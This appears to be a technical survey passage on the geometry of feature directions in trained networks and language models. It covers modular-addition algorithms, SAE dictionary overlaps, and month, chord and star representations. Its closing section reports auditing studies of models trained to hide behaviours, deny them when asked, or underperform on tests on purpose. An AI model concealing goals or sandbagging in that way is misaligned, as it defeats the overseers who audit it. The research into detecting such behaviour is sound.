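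The network with ordinary attention used the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. This algorithm adds the two angles by multiplying sines and cosines. The other network used what they call the pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two embeddings. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Every sum has its own line, so the network only needs to identify which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU.

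The weakness of this method is pairs of opposite numbers. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums are different. With w = 2πk/59, the scores of the two algorithms are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite. No pair is exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, and a network can use several circles so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

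To check which algorithm each network used, Zhong and colleagues kept one circle of the embedding and removed the rest. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for certain differences between a and b. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its remaining scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. In the network with ordinary attention, accuracy didn't depend on the difference. We therefore can't identify which pairs of inputs are fragile from a circular Gram matrix alone, and need to know the algorithm as well.

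The pizza network's embeddings contained three further circles that contributed little to its answers. These circles alone gave an accuracy of only 16.7%.

As the researchers increased the strength of attention, networks with circular embeddings switched quite sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. Some networks near the boundary may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

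Circles were also less common than the earlier work had suggested. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had embeddings that met the researchers' threshold for a circle. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The other embeddings included lines and three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of the algorithms behind them to future work.

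## Released language models: feature directions compared with random ones

In the experiments described so far, the researchers either chose the features or could infer them from the task. Nobody has a list of the features in a released language model, so any claim that its feature directions are ordered depends on comparing them with the same number of random directions in the same dimension. Most studies examine either the output matrix, which has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, or the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and some omit this comparison.

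### What random directions already achieve

The overlap of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has a root mean square of 1/√d. To estimate the largest overlap in a whole set, we can use a tail bound that Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, apply to random directions. The chance that two of them overlap by more than t in absolute value is at most 2exp(−(d − 1)t²/2). A set of n vectors has about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs above t is at most n²exp(−(d − 1)t²/2), which falls to 1 at

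t = √(4 ln n / (d − 1)).

For 65,536 vectors in 4,096 dimensions this gives 0.104. The bound is slightly generous, and the largest overlap is usually just under 0.10. The same calculation for three real matrix sizes gives:

| Size taken from | Directions | Dimensions | Welch bound | Typical random overlap | Largest random overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an SAE for Qwen3-8B | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.0151 | 0.0156 | 0.10 |
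| output matrix of the smallest GPT-2 | 50,257 | 768 | 0.0358 | 0.0361 | 0.22 |
| an SAE for SmolLM2-135M | 36,864 | 576 | 0.0413 | 0.0417 | 0.25 |

As with the 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions, the typical overlap is close to the Welch bound (within 4% in every row), so the largest overlap is more informative. For random directions, the largest overlap is about six times the bound. A larger value in a trained set would show that some features are related or nearly duplicated.

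Small regular shapes would stand out, because overlaps as large as those in a triangle or a pentagon almost never occur among random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Large simplices are much harder to detect. In a simplex with 50 corners, every overlap is −0.02, about the size of a typical overlap between random directions, so only the equality of its overlaps would distinguish it from 50 random directions.

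### The output matrices of four model families

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied the output matrices of models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, the largest with about 70 billion parameters. Each matrix has one row per token. After scaling the rows to unit length, they found that the mean squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/d, where d is the width of the model. They take this as agreement with their version of the toy autoencoder, in which the most frequent features come close to the Welch bound.

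Random rows would also give 1/d. For the smallest GPT-2, the square of the Welch bound is 1/780 and the random value is 1/768, a difference of 1.5%. Liu and colleagues describe their measurements as quite noisy and did not fit a line to them, so the data can't distinguish the two values.

They also report that the part of the models' loss that depends on width falls as 1/d^0.91, close to the 1/d that their toy model predicts. This supports the idea that overlap between token directions limits performance. It is only weak evidence about how the directions are arranged, because any arrangement with a mean squared overlap of about 1/d would give the same prediction.

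The evidence that trained directions resemble an equiangular tight frame (ETF) comes only from the toy networks. These had 1,000 features, and the frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α. A modified form of weight decay pushed all the directions towards length 1. The directions for the more frequent features ended up slightly longer than 1, and there were usually about d²/2 of them, which is close to the largest size an ETF can have in d dimensions. For these features, Liu and colleagues computed the variance of the absolute overlaps, which is zero in an ETF. In most networks it was much smaller than for random vectors, especially when the features had similar frequencies, but in some networks with large α it was greater. Token frequencies in real text have α close to 1, in the middle of the range they tested.

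The same test would be easy to apply to the released models. For random directions, the variance of the absolute overlaps is about 36% of their mean square (exactly 1 − 2/π in the limit of many dimensions), while for an ETF it is 0%. Liu and colleagues calculated the variance for every released model while calculating the mean square, but compared it with random vectors only for the toy networks. The smallest GPT-2 cannot have an exact ETF, because 50,257 vectors in 768 dimensions do not meet the arithmetic conditions that an ETF must satisfy.

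### Leverage and the best linear reading

Borobia and colleagues compared released matrices with random ones by measuring how much interference remains with the best possible linear reader. The toy autoencoder reads feature i by taking the inner product of the activation with Wᵢ, but a different reading vector g may pick up less interference. The best g minimizes the sum of (g·Wⱼ)² over the other features, subject to g·Wᵢ = 1 so that the feature's own strength comes out correctly.

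The answer depends on the leverage ℓᵢ = WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ, where F is the frame operator. Including feature i, the sum of squares is gᵀFg. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

1 = (g·Wᵢ)² ≤ (gᵀFg)(WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ) = (gᵀFg)ℓᵢ,

so gᵀFg is at least 1/ℓᵢ. The vector g = F⁻¹Wᵢ/ℓᵢ achieves this value. Feature i contributes exactly 1 of it, so the least possible interference is 1/ℓᵢ − 1.

The leverages of n features add up to d. With that sum fixed, the total interference is smallest when every leverage equals d/n, and it is then n(n − d)/d. This is the same floor as in the proof of the Welch bound. The ratio of a dictionary's interference to the floor is therefore

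R = (d / (n(n − d))) · Σᵢ (1/ℓᵢ − 1).

R is 1 if all the leverages are equal, and above 1 otherwise. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the three corners of the triangle each have leverage 2/3, and heads and tails each have leverage 1/2. The interference is 3 × ½ + 2 × 1 = 3.5 and the floor is 10/3, so R is 1.05. So a set made entirely of regular shapes can be above the floor if some shapes are more crowded than others.

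For unit vectors, R = 1 for every tight frame and for any arrangement whose Gram matrix belongs to a symmetric association scheme. The leverages are the diagonal entries of the projector onto the Gram matrix's nonzero eigenspaces. In a scheme, this projector is a sum of projectors onto strata, each with a constant diagonal, so the leverages are all equal. For example, the widest antiprism isn't tight, but all its corners have leverage 3/8. A ratio clearly above 1 therefore rules out both a tight frame and a single scheme for the whole dictionary.

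A ratio of 1 proves much less. Borobia and colleagues give the example of several copies of the same perpendicular axes, for which R is exactly 1 even though no reader could distinguish features that share an axis. Random directions have nearly equal leverages, so their R is also very close to 1.

### Forty released matrices

The abstract of the paper describes the 40 matrices as 24 SAE dictionaries and 16 weight matrices from a hybrid language model, while one passage in the body calls all 40 sparse autoencoders. The dataset table agrees with the abstract. The 16 weight matrices come from LFM2.5-350M, which mixes convolution and attention layers, and each column is the direction in which one neuron changes the model's activation. Borobia and colleagues scaled every column to unit length and compared each matrix with random directions of the same number and dimension:

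| Matrices | Number | Directions per dimension | Ratio R |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs for three Qwen models | 11 | 16 | 1.0055–1.2018 |
| SAEs for Pythia-160m | 3 | 5.3–85.3 | 1.0674–1.0749 |
| SAEs for SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 64 | 1.0105–1.1351 |
| weight matrices of LFM2.5-350M | 16 | 4.5 | 1.0083 and above |
| SAEs for a randomly initialised SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 64 | 1.0038–1.0065 |
| random directions | 7 | 4.5–85.3 | 1.0000–1.0005 |

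All 40 released matrices have a higher ratio than random directions of the same size. By the standard of the best linear reader, the trained dictionaries are arranged slightly worse than random ones. Some of their directions have low leverage, meaning they can be reproduced from the other directions with small coefficients. One plausible reason is that related features crowd into the same few dimensions, as the word clusters did in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders, but Borobia and colleagues didn't test this.

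EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained two sets of SAEs in the same way, on the same data and at the same ten layers, one for the trained SmolLM2 and one for a copy with random weights. The trained model's dictionary had the higher ratio at every layer, so most of the excess reflects what the model had learned, though the evidence comes from a single pair of models. Fitting an autoencoder also has some effect, because the ratios for the random-weight copy are still above the 1.0001 found for random directions of this size. The lowest ratio in the Qwen group, 1.0055, is within the range for the random-weight copy, although the dictionaries have different sizes.

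The ratio varied more with the layer than with the size of the dictionary. In Qwen3-8B it was 1.2018 at layer 17 and 1.0178 at layer 30. In Pythia-160m it was 1.0674 for the smaller dictionary and 1.0734 for one sixteen times as large, although the standard deviation of the leverages rose from 28% to 47% of their mean. Most of this extra variation must have been among features with high leverage, because R depends mainly on those with low leverage.

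A dictionary can also contain directions that its autoencoder never uses. These directions change the leverage of all the others but don't affect any output. This could matter a lot in large dictionaries, such as the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, where most directions never became active in the sample.

A higher ratio also doesn't measure how well the features can be read in practice. Borobia and colleagues prove that low leverage limits how many features can be active before every linear threshold fails for some combination. If 36,864 directions in 576 dimensions had equal leverages, failure would be guaranteed at 26 active features. All 40 released matrices reach guaranteed failure with between 4 and 40 fewer active features than random directions do. But the SmolLM2 autoencoders use 64 active features at a time, and at that number failure is guaranteed for random directions too. The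 guarantee applies only to linear readers and to the worst combination of features, which may never occur. Shi and colleagues point out that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to read every combination, while sparse optimisation can succeed with a width that is linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

### What training can do to the overlaps

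Borobia and colleagues also optimised directions without a language model, to see what gradient descent can achieve when low interference is the goal. In 36 runs, they minimised the total squared overlap of unit vectors across twelve combinations of dimension (16, 32 or 64) and number of features (2 to 16 times the dimension). Every run reached the lower bound on this total, and the frame operator was within about 0.2% of a multiple of the identity, so gradient descent found tight frames.

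In another 36 runs, they minimised a smooth approximation to the largest overlap. The largest overlap can equal the Welch bound only in an ETF, and in these runs it remained about 3.1 times the bound. They note that none of the twelve sizes is guaranteed to have an ETF. In fact, the arithmetic conditions for real ETFs rule out all twelve, so the runs could not have reached the bound. Tight frames, by contrast, are easy to find because most sizes allow a large continuous family of them.

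They then trained 400 small networks on a task in which d neurons have to compute the ReLU of each of n inputs separately. In the main experiments n was 2d. With the usual squared error as the loss, some features received much shorter directions than others, and R was between 18 and 33. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, R was almost exactly 1. Random directions have nearly the same ratio, but another measure separates the two. We can ask how many all-or-nothing features can be active at once before the worst feature can no longer be detected by any linear threshold. The answer is a number κ, and detection is guaranteed as long as fewer than κ features are active:

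| Dimensions | R, trained | R, random | κ, trained | κ, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0006 | 1.0187 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.0003 | 1.0099 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 1.0002 | 1.0049 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

At 200 dimensions, the trained directions allow eight active features and the random ones six, although their average interference differs by less than half a percent. Training therefore produced an advantage that does not show in the average. The advantage shrinks from 42% at 50 dimensions to 18% at 400. All the networks trained for the same number of steps, so the widest may have needed more, but random directions may also become harder to improve on as the dimension grows. Computing κ requires solving one optimisation problem per feature, and Borobia and colleagues did not attempt it for the released dictionaries.

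### Simplices for categories of words

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim of a regular shape in a released model. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, they estimated a vector for each of more than 900 concepts from the output matrices of Gemma and LLaMA-3, using word lists from the WordNet database. They report that the vectors for the members of a category, such as different kinds of animal, form the corners of a simplex. They also report that the vector for a broader concept, such as "animal", is perpendicular to the difference between the vector for a narrower one, such as "mammal", and its own.

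Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that both patterns are close to automatic in high dimensions and also appear for sets of unrelated words. Part of the problem is that "simplex", in its general sense, describes any K points that don't all lie in a space of fewer than K − 1 dimensions. K random points in 2,048 dimensions meet this condition with probability 1 for any K up to 2,049.

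Even an almost regular simplex can arise without training. A few nearly perpendicular vectors of equal length form one once we subtract their mean, as with the class means of image classifiers. Four unrelated words with such vectors will therefore look like a regular tetrahedron in a plot.

Perpendicular hierarchies can arise in the same way. Take N perpendicular unit vectors, one for each word, and let a be their average. Choose any k of the words and let m be the average of their vectors. Then

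a·m = k · (1/N) · (1/k) = 1/N and a·a = N · (1/N)² = 1/N,

so a is perpendicular to m − a. The k words could be the mammals among the animals or k words drawn from a hat. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate than a plain average, and real word vectors are not exactly perpendicular, but the calculation shows why the pattern alone is weak evidence of hierarchy.

Despite this objection, the model may still have a direction for "animal". We could test that by estimating the direction from some animal words and checking whether it picks out other animal words, or whether adding it to an activation makes animal words more likely. A fair control for the geometry would repeat the whole estimate with random word lists of the same sizes, nested in the same way. A real effect of meaning would then have to appear as a difference from the control, such as animal words being closer together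 than random words.

### Dictionaries made nearly orthogonal

We can train a dictionary's directions to spread evenly if they don't do so by themselves. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) started from an existing SAE with 65,536 directions for Gemma 2 2B and continued its training with a penalty on the squared overlaps between directions. To save time, they computed the penalty at each step on 1,024 randomly chosen directions. They then fixed the dictionary, inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of 26, and adjusted the rest of the model to work with it. They used a collection of mathematics problems for both stages.

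The overlaps were largest with no penalty and fell steadily as Miller and colleagues increased its weight. They conclude that features do not tend towards orthogonality unless training explicitly encourages it. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, didn't change significantly.

Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so by the Welch bound, the mean squared overlap among all 65,536 directions can't be more than about 3.5% below the value for random directions. If the penalty reduced the average over the whole dictionary by more than that, the original directions must have overlapped more than random ones do. However, Miller and colleagues measured overlaps only among directions that became active on their test data. A small enough subset could overlap much less than random directions do, and up to 2,304 directions could be exactly perpendicular. The researchers mainly compare their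 results with the dictionary trained without a penalty, which shows that the penalty reduces overlap but not whether the directions overlap less than random ones.

The penalty was meant to make edits more precise. In one example, the researchers replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" while the model solved a word problem about letters. The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the correct answer, 624. In a larger test with 12 features for first names and 3,960 examples, they report that a stronger penalty made these replacements more successful. This is some evidence that smaller overlaps matter for behaviour, and it doesn't depend on the directions forming any particular shape.

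### Has anyone found a design or a scheme?

There seems to be no published report of a nontrivial spherical design or association scheme formed by a whole released dictionary. None of the three groups that measured overlaps in released models tested for one. For designs, the sizes of the dictionaries already settle much of the question. Miller and colleagues list Welch's bounds for higher powers of the overlaps, and the fourth power gives a simple test. In a design of strength 4, the average of (x·y)⁴ over all n² ordered pairs must equal its average over the sphere, which is 3/(d(d + 2)). The n pairs of a vector with itself contribute 1/n, and no other pair can contribute less than zero. So

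n ≥ d(d + 2)/3.

Strength 4 requires at least 5.6 million directions in 4,096 dimensions. Even in the 576 dimensions of SmolLM2 it requires 110,976, three times as many as the dictionaries have. None of the 40 matrices has enough directions, so the highest strength any of them could have is 3.

A design of strength 2 or 3 must be a tight frame, so its ratio R must be exactly 1. All 40 ratios are above 1, which rules out designs of strength 2 and, by the argument about strata, a single symmetric scheme. Random directions, or a perfect design measured with a little noise, would also fail this exact test, so the distance of R from 1 matters more. Measured by that distance, the released dictionaries are further from any tight frame or scheme than random directions are.

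These results don't rule out regular shapes formed by a few features within a dictionary, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. Searching for them would mean checking an enormous number of subsets. For triangles, pentagons and other small shapes with large overlaps, random directions would produce almost no false matches, so the harder problem would be distinguishing a regular shape from an ordinary cluster of related features. The earlier search by eye through clusters of Mistral 7B's SAE features found little besides the days of the week and the months, which suggests that striking cases are rare.

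## Released language models: word families with symmetric statistics

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the weekday and month circles by systematically searching SAE dictionaries. They reasoned that an autoencoder needs many similar directions to cover a feature that fills a plane, so they grouped the dictionary directions for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by their overlaps. They then rebuilt the models' activations from one group at a time and looked at the main axes of variation. The weekdays and the months lay in calendar order around circles in both models, and the years of the 20th century also lay in order around a circle in GPT-2.

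To see whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". GPT-2 has both circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about what guessing would give. Llama 3 8B answered 29 weekday and 143 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the starting day or month to another position on its circle and replaced the rest of the word's activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer scores almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The models therefore use the circle to identify the starting day or month, but this doesn't prove that they add by rotating around it.

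### Seven days or a continuous ring

A circle of weekdays could represent time continuously, with Tuesday noon a little further round than Tuesday morning. Engels and colleagues saw signs of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early" and "very late" shifted a day's representation towards the neighbouring days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports evidence from Llama-3.1-8B that favours seven separate states. The researchers drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations of the seven days and moved an early-layer activation along it at constant speed. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days.

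They did find small shifts for the time of day, of at most 6.3°, but phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute, while an equally large step out of the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", mostly moved the activation inwards from one of the two days instead of along the arc between them.

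A finite association scheme is a reasonable description of the weekdays. Neighbours in a regular heptagon are 51.4° apart, and Gupta and colleagues measured angles between 44° and 60° for neighbouring days in Llama. Days two steps apart must then be between 88° and 120° apart, and days three steps apart more than 130°. These ranges don't overlap, so sorting pairs of days by angle gives exactly the heptagon's scheme, even though the days are unevenly spaced.

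Gupta and colleagues also took sentences from the web that ended in a weekday and replaced the day with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven activations together. Subtracting their average removed this shift and reduced the scatter around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, so the centred Gram matrix is better to classify than the raw one.

### From word counts to circles

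Karkada and colleagues derive the circles from counts of which words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together, and PᵢPⱼ the value we would expect if they were independent. The normalised co-occurrence matrix has entries

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

An entry is zero if the two words occur together as often as expected by chance, positive (up to 2) if more often, and negative (down to −2) if less often.

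Methods such as word2vec learn an embedding for each word from these co-occurrences alone. Karkada and co-workers showed earlier that training makes the inner products of the embeddings approximately match M*. With a limited number of dimensions, the best match uses the eigenvectors of M* with the largest eigenvalues. Coordinate μ of word i is then √|λ_μ| times entry i of eigenvector μ.

Now suppose that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them. The part of M* for the twelve months is then circulant, like the Gram matrices for modular addition, and its eigenvectors are waves. After centring, month m has the coordinates

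√(λₖ/6) · (cos 30km°, sin 30km°)

for each frequency k from 1 to 5 with a positive eigenvalue, and possibly one more coordinate that alternates in sign from month to month.

Co-occurrence falls off smoothly as the interval between two months grows, so low-frequency waves have the largest eigenvalues. The first two coordinates therefore place the months on a circle, which they go round once a year. In the next two, the months go round twice a year. If we plot one of these as height above the circle, it rises and falls twice, which bends the ring into a saddle. These higher frequencies are the "ripples" that researchers had seen in three-dimensional plots.

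Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction on word embeddings from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and on the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, and found the same shapes in both. The comparison with Gemma relies mainly on plots. "May" was out of place on the circle of months because it is also a verb. When the prompt was only that word, it stayed out of place through all of Gemma's layers, but in the prompt "The month of the year is May", it moved closer to its place from layer to layer. The months also formed a circle in the bag-of-words autoencoders that Prieto and colleagues trained.

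### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

The circle doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry of M* to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, and computed new 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and their inner products nearly matched the deleted entries.

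The information comes from other seasonal words. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and the reverse is true of "beach". Two months that occur with the same seasonal words get similar embeddings even if they never occur together. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

Karkada and colleagues explain this with a model in which every seasonal word has a preferred time of year. The largest eigenvalues, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to the number of such words. Deleting the months' co-occurrences with one another changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, however large the vocabulary is, so with enough seasonal words it barely affects the leading eigenvectors. We therefore can't infer from a circle that the months occurred together in the training data.

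### The months as an association scheme

Storan and colleagues extend the argument from intervals on a cycle to any finite group. If a group of rearrangements of the words leaves M* unchanged, and for each pair of words exactly one rearrangement takes the first to the second, then the coordinates of the embeddings are entries of the group's irreducible representations. Networks trained on a group operation also learn such representations, but here the group comes from the statistics of text.

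For the months, the group is the twelve shifts around the year. Two months can be 0 to 6 months apart, which gives the seven relations of the 12-cycle's scheme, including the identity. The scheme has seven strata, V₀ to V₆, one for each frequency. The scheme is the same for every text, but the weights on the strata depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls as months get further apart.

Storan and colleagues estimated M* from 17 million words of Wikipedia. Replacing each entry with the average for its interval explained 87% of the variation. The four largest eigenvalues were 2.17 and 1.59, with eigenvectors close to V₁, and 0.88 and 0.76, with eigenvectors close to V₂. Exact symmetry would make the two members of each pair equal. Averaging them gives weights of roughly 1.88 on V₁ and 0.82 on V₂, from which we can calculate the overlaps between months:

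| Months apart | Pairs | Overlap with V₁ alone | Overlap with V₁ and V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 12 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 12 | −0.87 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 6 | −1.00 | −0.39 |

With both strata, the most dissimilar months are four months apart, not six. January and July are opposite each other on the circle, but the second frequency gives them the same coordinates, which brings them closer together. "A circle of months" is an incomplete label because the weight on V₂ changes which months interfere most. The familiar saddle shows only one of V₂'s two dimensions. In the saddle, the overlap of two months depends on the season as well as the interval between them, so the saddle alone doesn't fit the scheme.

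Separating the month "May" from the verb raised the average cosine between predicted and measured positions from 0.90 to 0.96. However, Storan and colleagues computed both sets of positions from the same M*. The high cosine confirms that the counts are nearly symmetric, but it isn't an independent test of what a language model learns.

### Chords, and why symmetric relations are not always enough

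Major and minor chords have a more complicated symmetry. Each consists of three notes, such as C, E and G for C major. Transposition moves every note up or down by the same number of semitones. Inversion reflects the scale, which turns major chords into minor ones and vice versa. There are twelve transpositions and twelve inversions. For any two of the 24 major and minor chords, exactly one of these 24 operations takes the first to the second.

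This symmetry leaves 19 free numbers in M*, which correspond to 19 symmetric relations between chords. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords fitted the 371 Bach chorales nearly as well. The PLR group from music theory also leaves 19 free numbers, but it explained only 44.2% of the variation, while this symmetry explained 82.2%, so the good fit isn't simply due to the number of parameters.

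But the 19 relations don't form an association scheme. To see why, take two of them that come from inversions, the reflections of this group:

- Parallel chords have the same root, like C major and C minor.
- Relative chords have the same key signature, like E♭ major and C minor.

Going from C major to its parallel chord, C minor, and then to that chord's relative leads to E♭ major. The same two steps from E♭ major lead to E♭ minor and then G♭ major. So there is one such path from C major to E♭ major and none in the other direction. The triangle condition fails because it requires these counts to be equal, since both ordered pairs belong to the same symmetric relation, "three semitones apart and of the same type".

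The adjacency matrices of the two relations are symmetric, but their product isn't. No linear combination of the 19 symmetric matrices can equal it, so their span is not closed under multiplication.

As with the twisted antiprism, we can restore the triangle condition by separating the two directions. Fourteen of the relations are their own reverse, and the other five split in two, which gives 24. Their matrices don't commute, so many mathematicians would call this a coherent configuration and reserve the name "association scheme" for the commuting case. If we require only invariance under transposition, major and minor chords also become two kinds of points, as triangle corners and opposed pairs did in the rock-paper-scissors example. That configuration has 26 symmetric relations: 7 among the majors, 7 among the minors and 12 between them.

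The label for a shape now has to include angles as well as weights. The group has four representations of dimension 1 and five of dimension 2. Each one-dimensional representation has one weight, as before. Each two-dimensional representation corresponds to a four-dimensional subspace, in which the Gram matrix can have two different eigenvalues, and an angle specifies which directions belong to which eigenvalue. This gives 4 + 5 × 3 = 19 numbers, one for each symmetric relation.

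The angle is visible in the plane with the largest eigenvalues. If we number the chords by their roots in semitones, major chord m is at angle 150m° + φ and minor chord n is at 150n° − φ. Moving up a fifth (seven semitones) rotates a chord by 7 × 150° = 1,050°, which is equivalent to −30°. Neighbouring chords of the same type are therefore a fifth apart, as in the "circle of fifths" of music theory. The major and minor chords form two regular 12-gons of equal size, and the offset between them, 2φ, depends on the music. The 12-gons can coincide, interleave evenly or sit anywhere in between without changing the configuration or the weights, so a discrete label can't determine the shape.

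The predicted and measured positions in this plane had an average cosine of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chords. In the next two planes the cosines were 0.94 and 0.80. Storan and colleagues also examined ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences. The cosine there was 0.91, compared with 0.29 for shuffled chords, but they chose the layer where the circle of fifths was clearest and estimated the predictions from that layer's own Gram matrix.

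The group has a commuting scheme based on its conjugacy classes, but it fits the chorales badly. It leaves only 9 free numbers and explains 43.5% of the variation. Under this scheme, C major has the same relation to E minor, with which it shares two notes, as to F♯ minor, with which it shares none. Requiring the matrices to commute would erase distinctions that matter in the music.

### Stars on a sphere

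Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked seven language models about the proximity of 188 stars and constellations, and found a spherical map of the sky in the models' activations. Storan and colleagues used the rotations of a sphere to explain this finding. These rotations form an infinite group, so they don't correspond to a finite scheme.

If the overlap between two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of waves, replace the strata. Harmonics of degree ℓ span a space of dimension 2ℓ + 1. The three dimensions of degree 1 give the sphere itself, and the five of degree 2 and seven of degree 3 add finer patterns.

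In five of the seven models, the main axes of variation followed this order of degrees fairly well, though far from exactly. In Mistral Large 2, the angle between two objects explained 49% of the variation in the Gram matrix, and degree 1 dominated the first four axes, although it has only three dimensions. Storan and colleagues attribute the extra axis mainly to the distinction between stars and constellations. With the best-fitting three-dimensional subspace, the cosine with the true positions was 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects. For degree 2, the cosine was 0.73, compared with 0.17 for shuffled objects. Of the other two models, Mixtral-8x22B was borderline, and in GPT-OSS-120B the angle explained only 7% of the variation.

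The 188 objects have no rotational symmetry, because no rotation of the sky moves every star onto another. They are also unevenly spread. The three harmonics of degree 1 are centred, perpendicular and of equal size over a set of points only if the set is a spherical 2-design. Storan and colleagues corrected for the uneven spread by giving more weight to objects in sparse regions.

They found a weaker version of the same sphere in the word counts of four old stargazing guides, with a cosine of 0.55 compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. But they had selected these guides from 24 astronomy books because objects close together in the sky tended to occur together in the text, so the selection guaranteed some agreement. A general sample of Wikipedia 130 times as large showed almost no such tendency. This explanation therefore works only if a model's training data contains enough text that mentions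 neighboring objects together.

### Open sequences, curves and words without symmetry

The statistics of historical years can depend only on the interval between them without producing an association scheme. A scheme requires every point to have the same number of partners under each relation. In the list of years from 1700 to 2020, 1850 has two partners under the relation "one year apart", but 1700 has only one. Refinement would separate each year from every other except its mirror image in the list, leaving 161 kinds of points for 321 years, which is too many for a useful label.

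Karkada and colleagues nevertheless found a short formula for the years' coordinates, which captures their regularity much better than any list of relations between the 321 points. If co-occurrence decays exponentially with the interval between years, the coordinates are again waves, but the number of cycles is not a whole number. In the limit of many closely spaced years, a wave with wavenumber k has amplitude √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), where the single parameter σ sets the rate of decay. These waves trace an open, rippled curve. Wikipedia embeddings follow it well apart from kinks at the two world wars, which have unusually many articles. In Gemma, years with the same last digits also had similar activations, because the model processes each digit separately.

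Some curves in language models have no obvious finite set of points to classify. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. They found that the model represents the current character count on curves in low-dimensional subspaces, that families of sparse features divide each curve into overlapping stretches, and that attention heads transform the curves. We could sample 50 points on such a curve and compute their Gram matrix, but the relations would depend on which points we chose.

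Most word families may have no useful symmetry. Storan and colleagues chose months, chords and stars because their statistics were symmetric, and acknowledge that many families lack this symmetry. For a family with no symmetry, the coherent configuration puts every ordered pair in its own relation, and the label is as long as the Gram matrix. We don't know how common the symmetric families are. When Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features by how hard they were to split into simpler parts, weekdays came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. They couldn't tell whether other high-ranking groups had a structure they had failed to recognise, whether most such features need more than two dimensions, or whether few such features exist.

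## What a classification could certify in an audit

An auditor of a language model wants to know whether training has given the model a tendency that its developer did not intend or disclose, such as flattering users, faking test results or favouring one country. A shape label would be useful in an audit if it ruled such a tendency in or out, or supported some other guarantee the auditor needs. Most successful audits so far have relied on prompting the model, and none of them used the angles between feature directions.

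### What auditors have relied on

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier exercises in which teams searched for a behaviour that other researchers had planted. In one, run by Marks and co-workers in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In the other, run by Taylor and co-workers, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

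Human teams can play such a game only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, submitting ten guesses each time. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many text fragments for the target model to continue outside the chat format.

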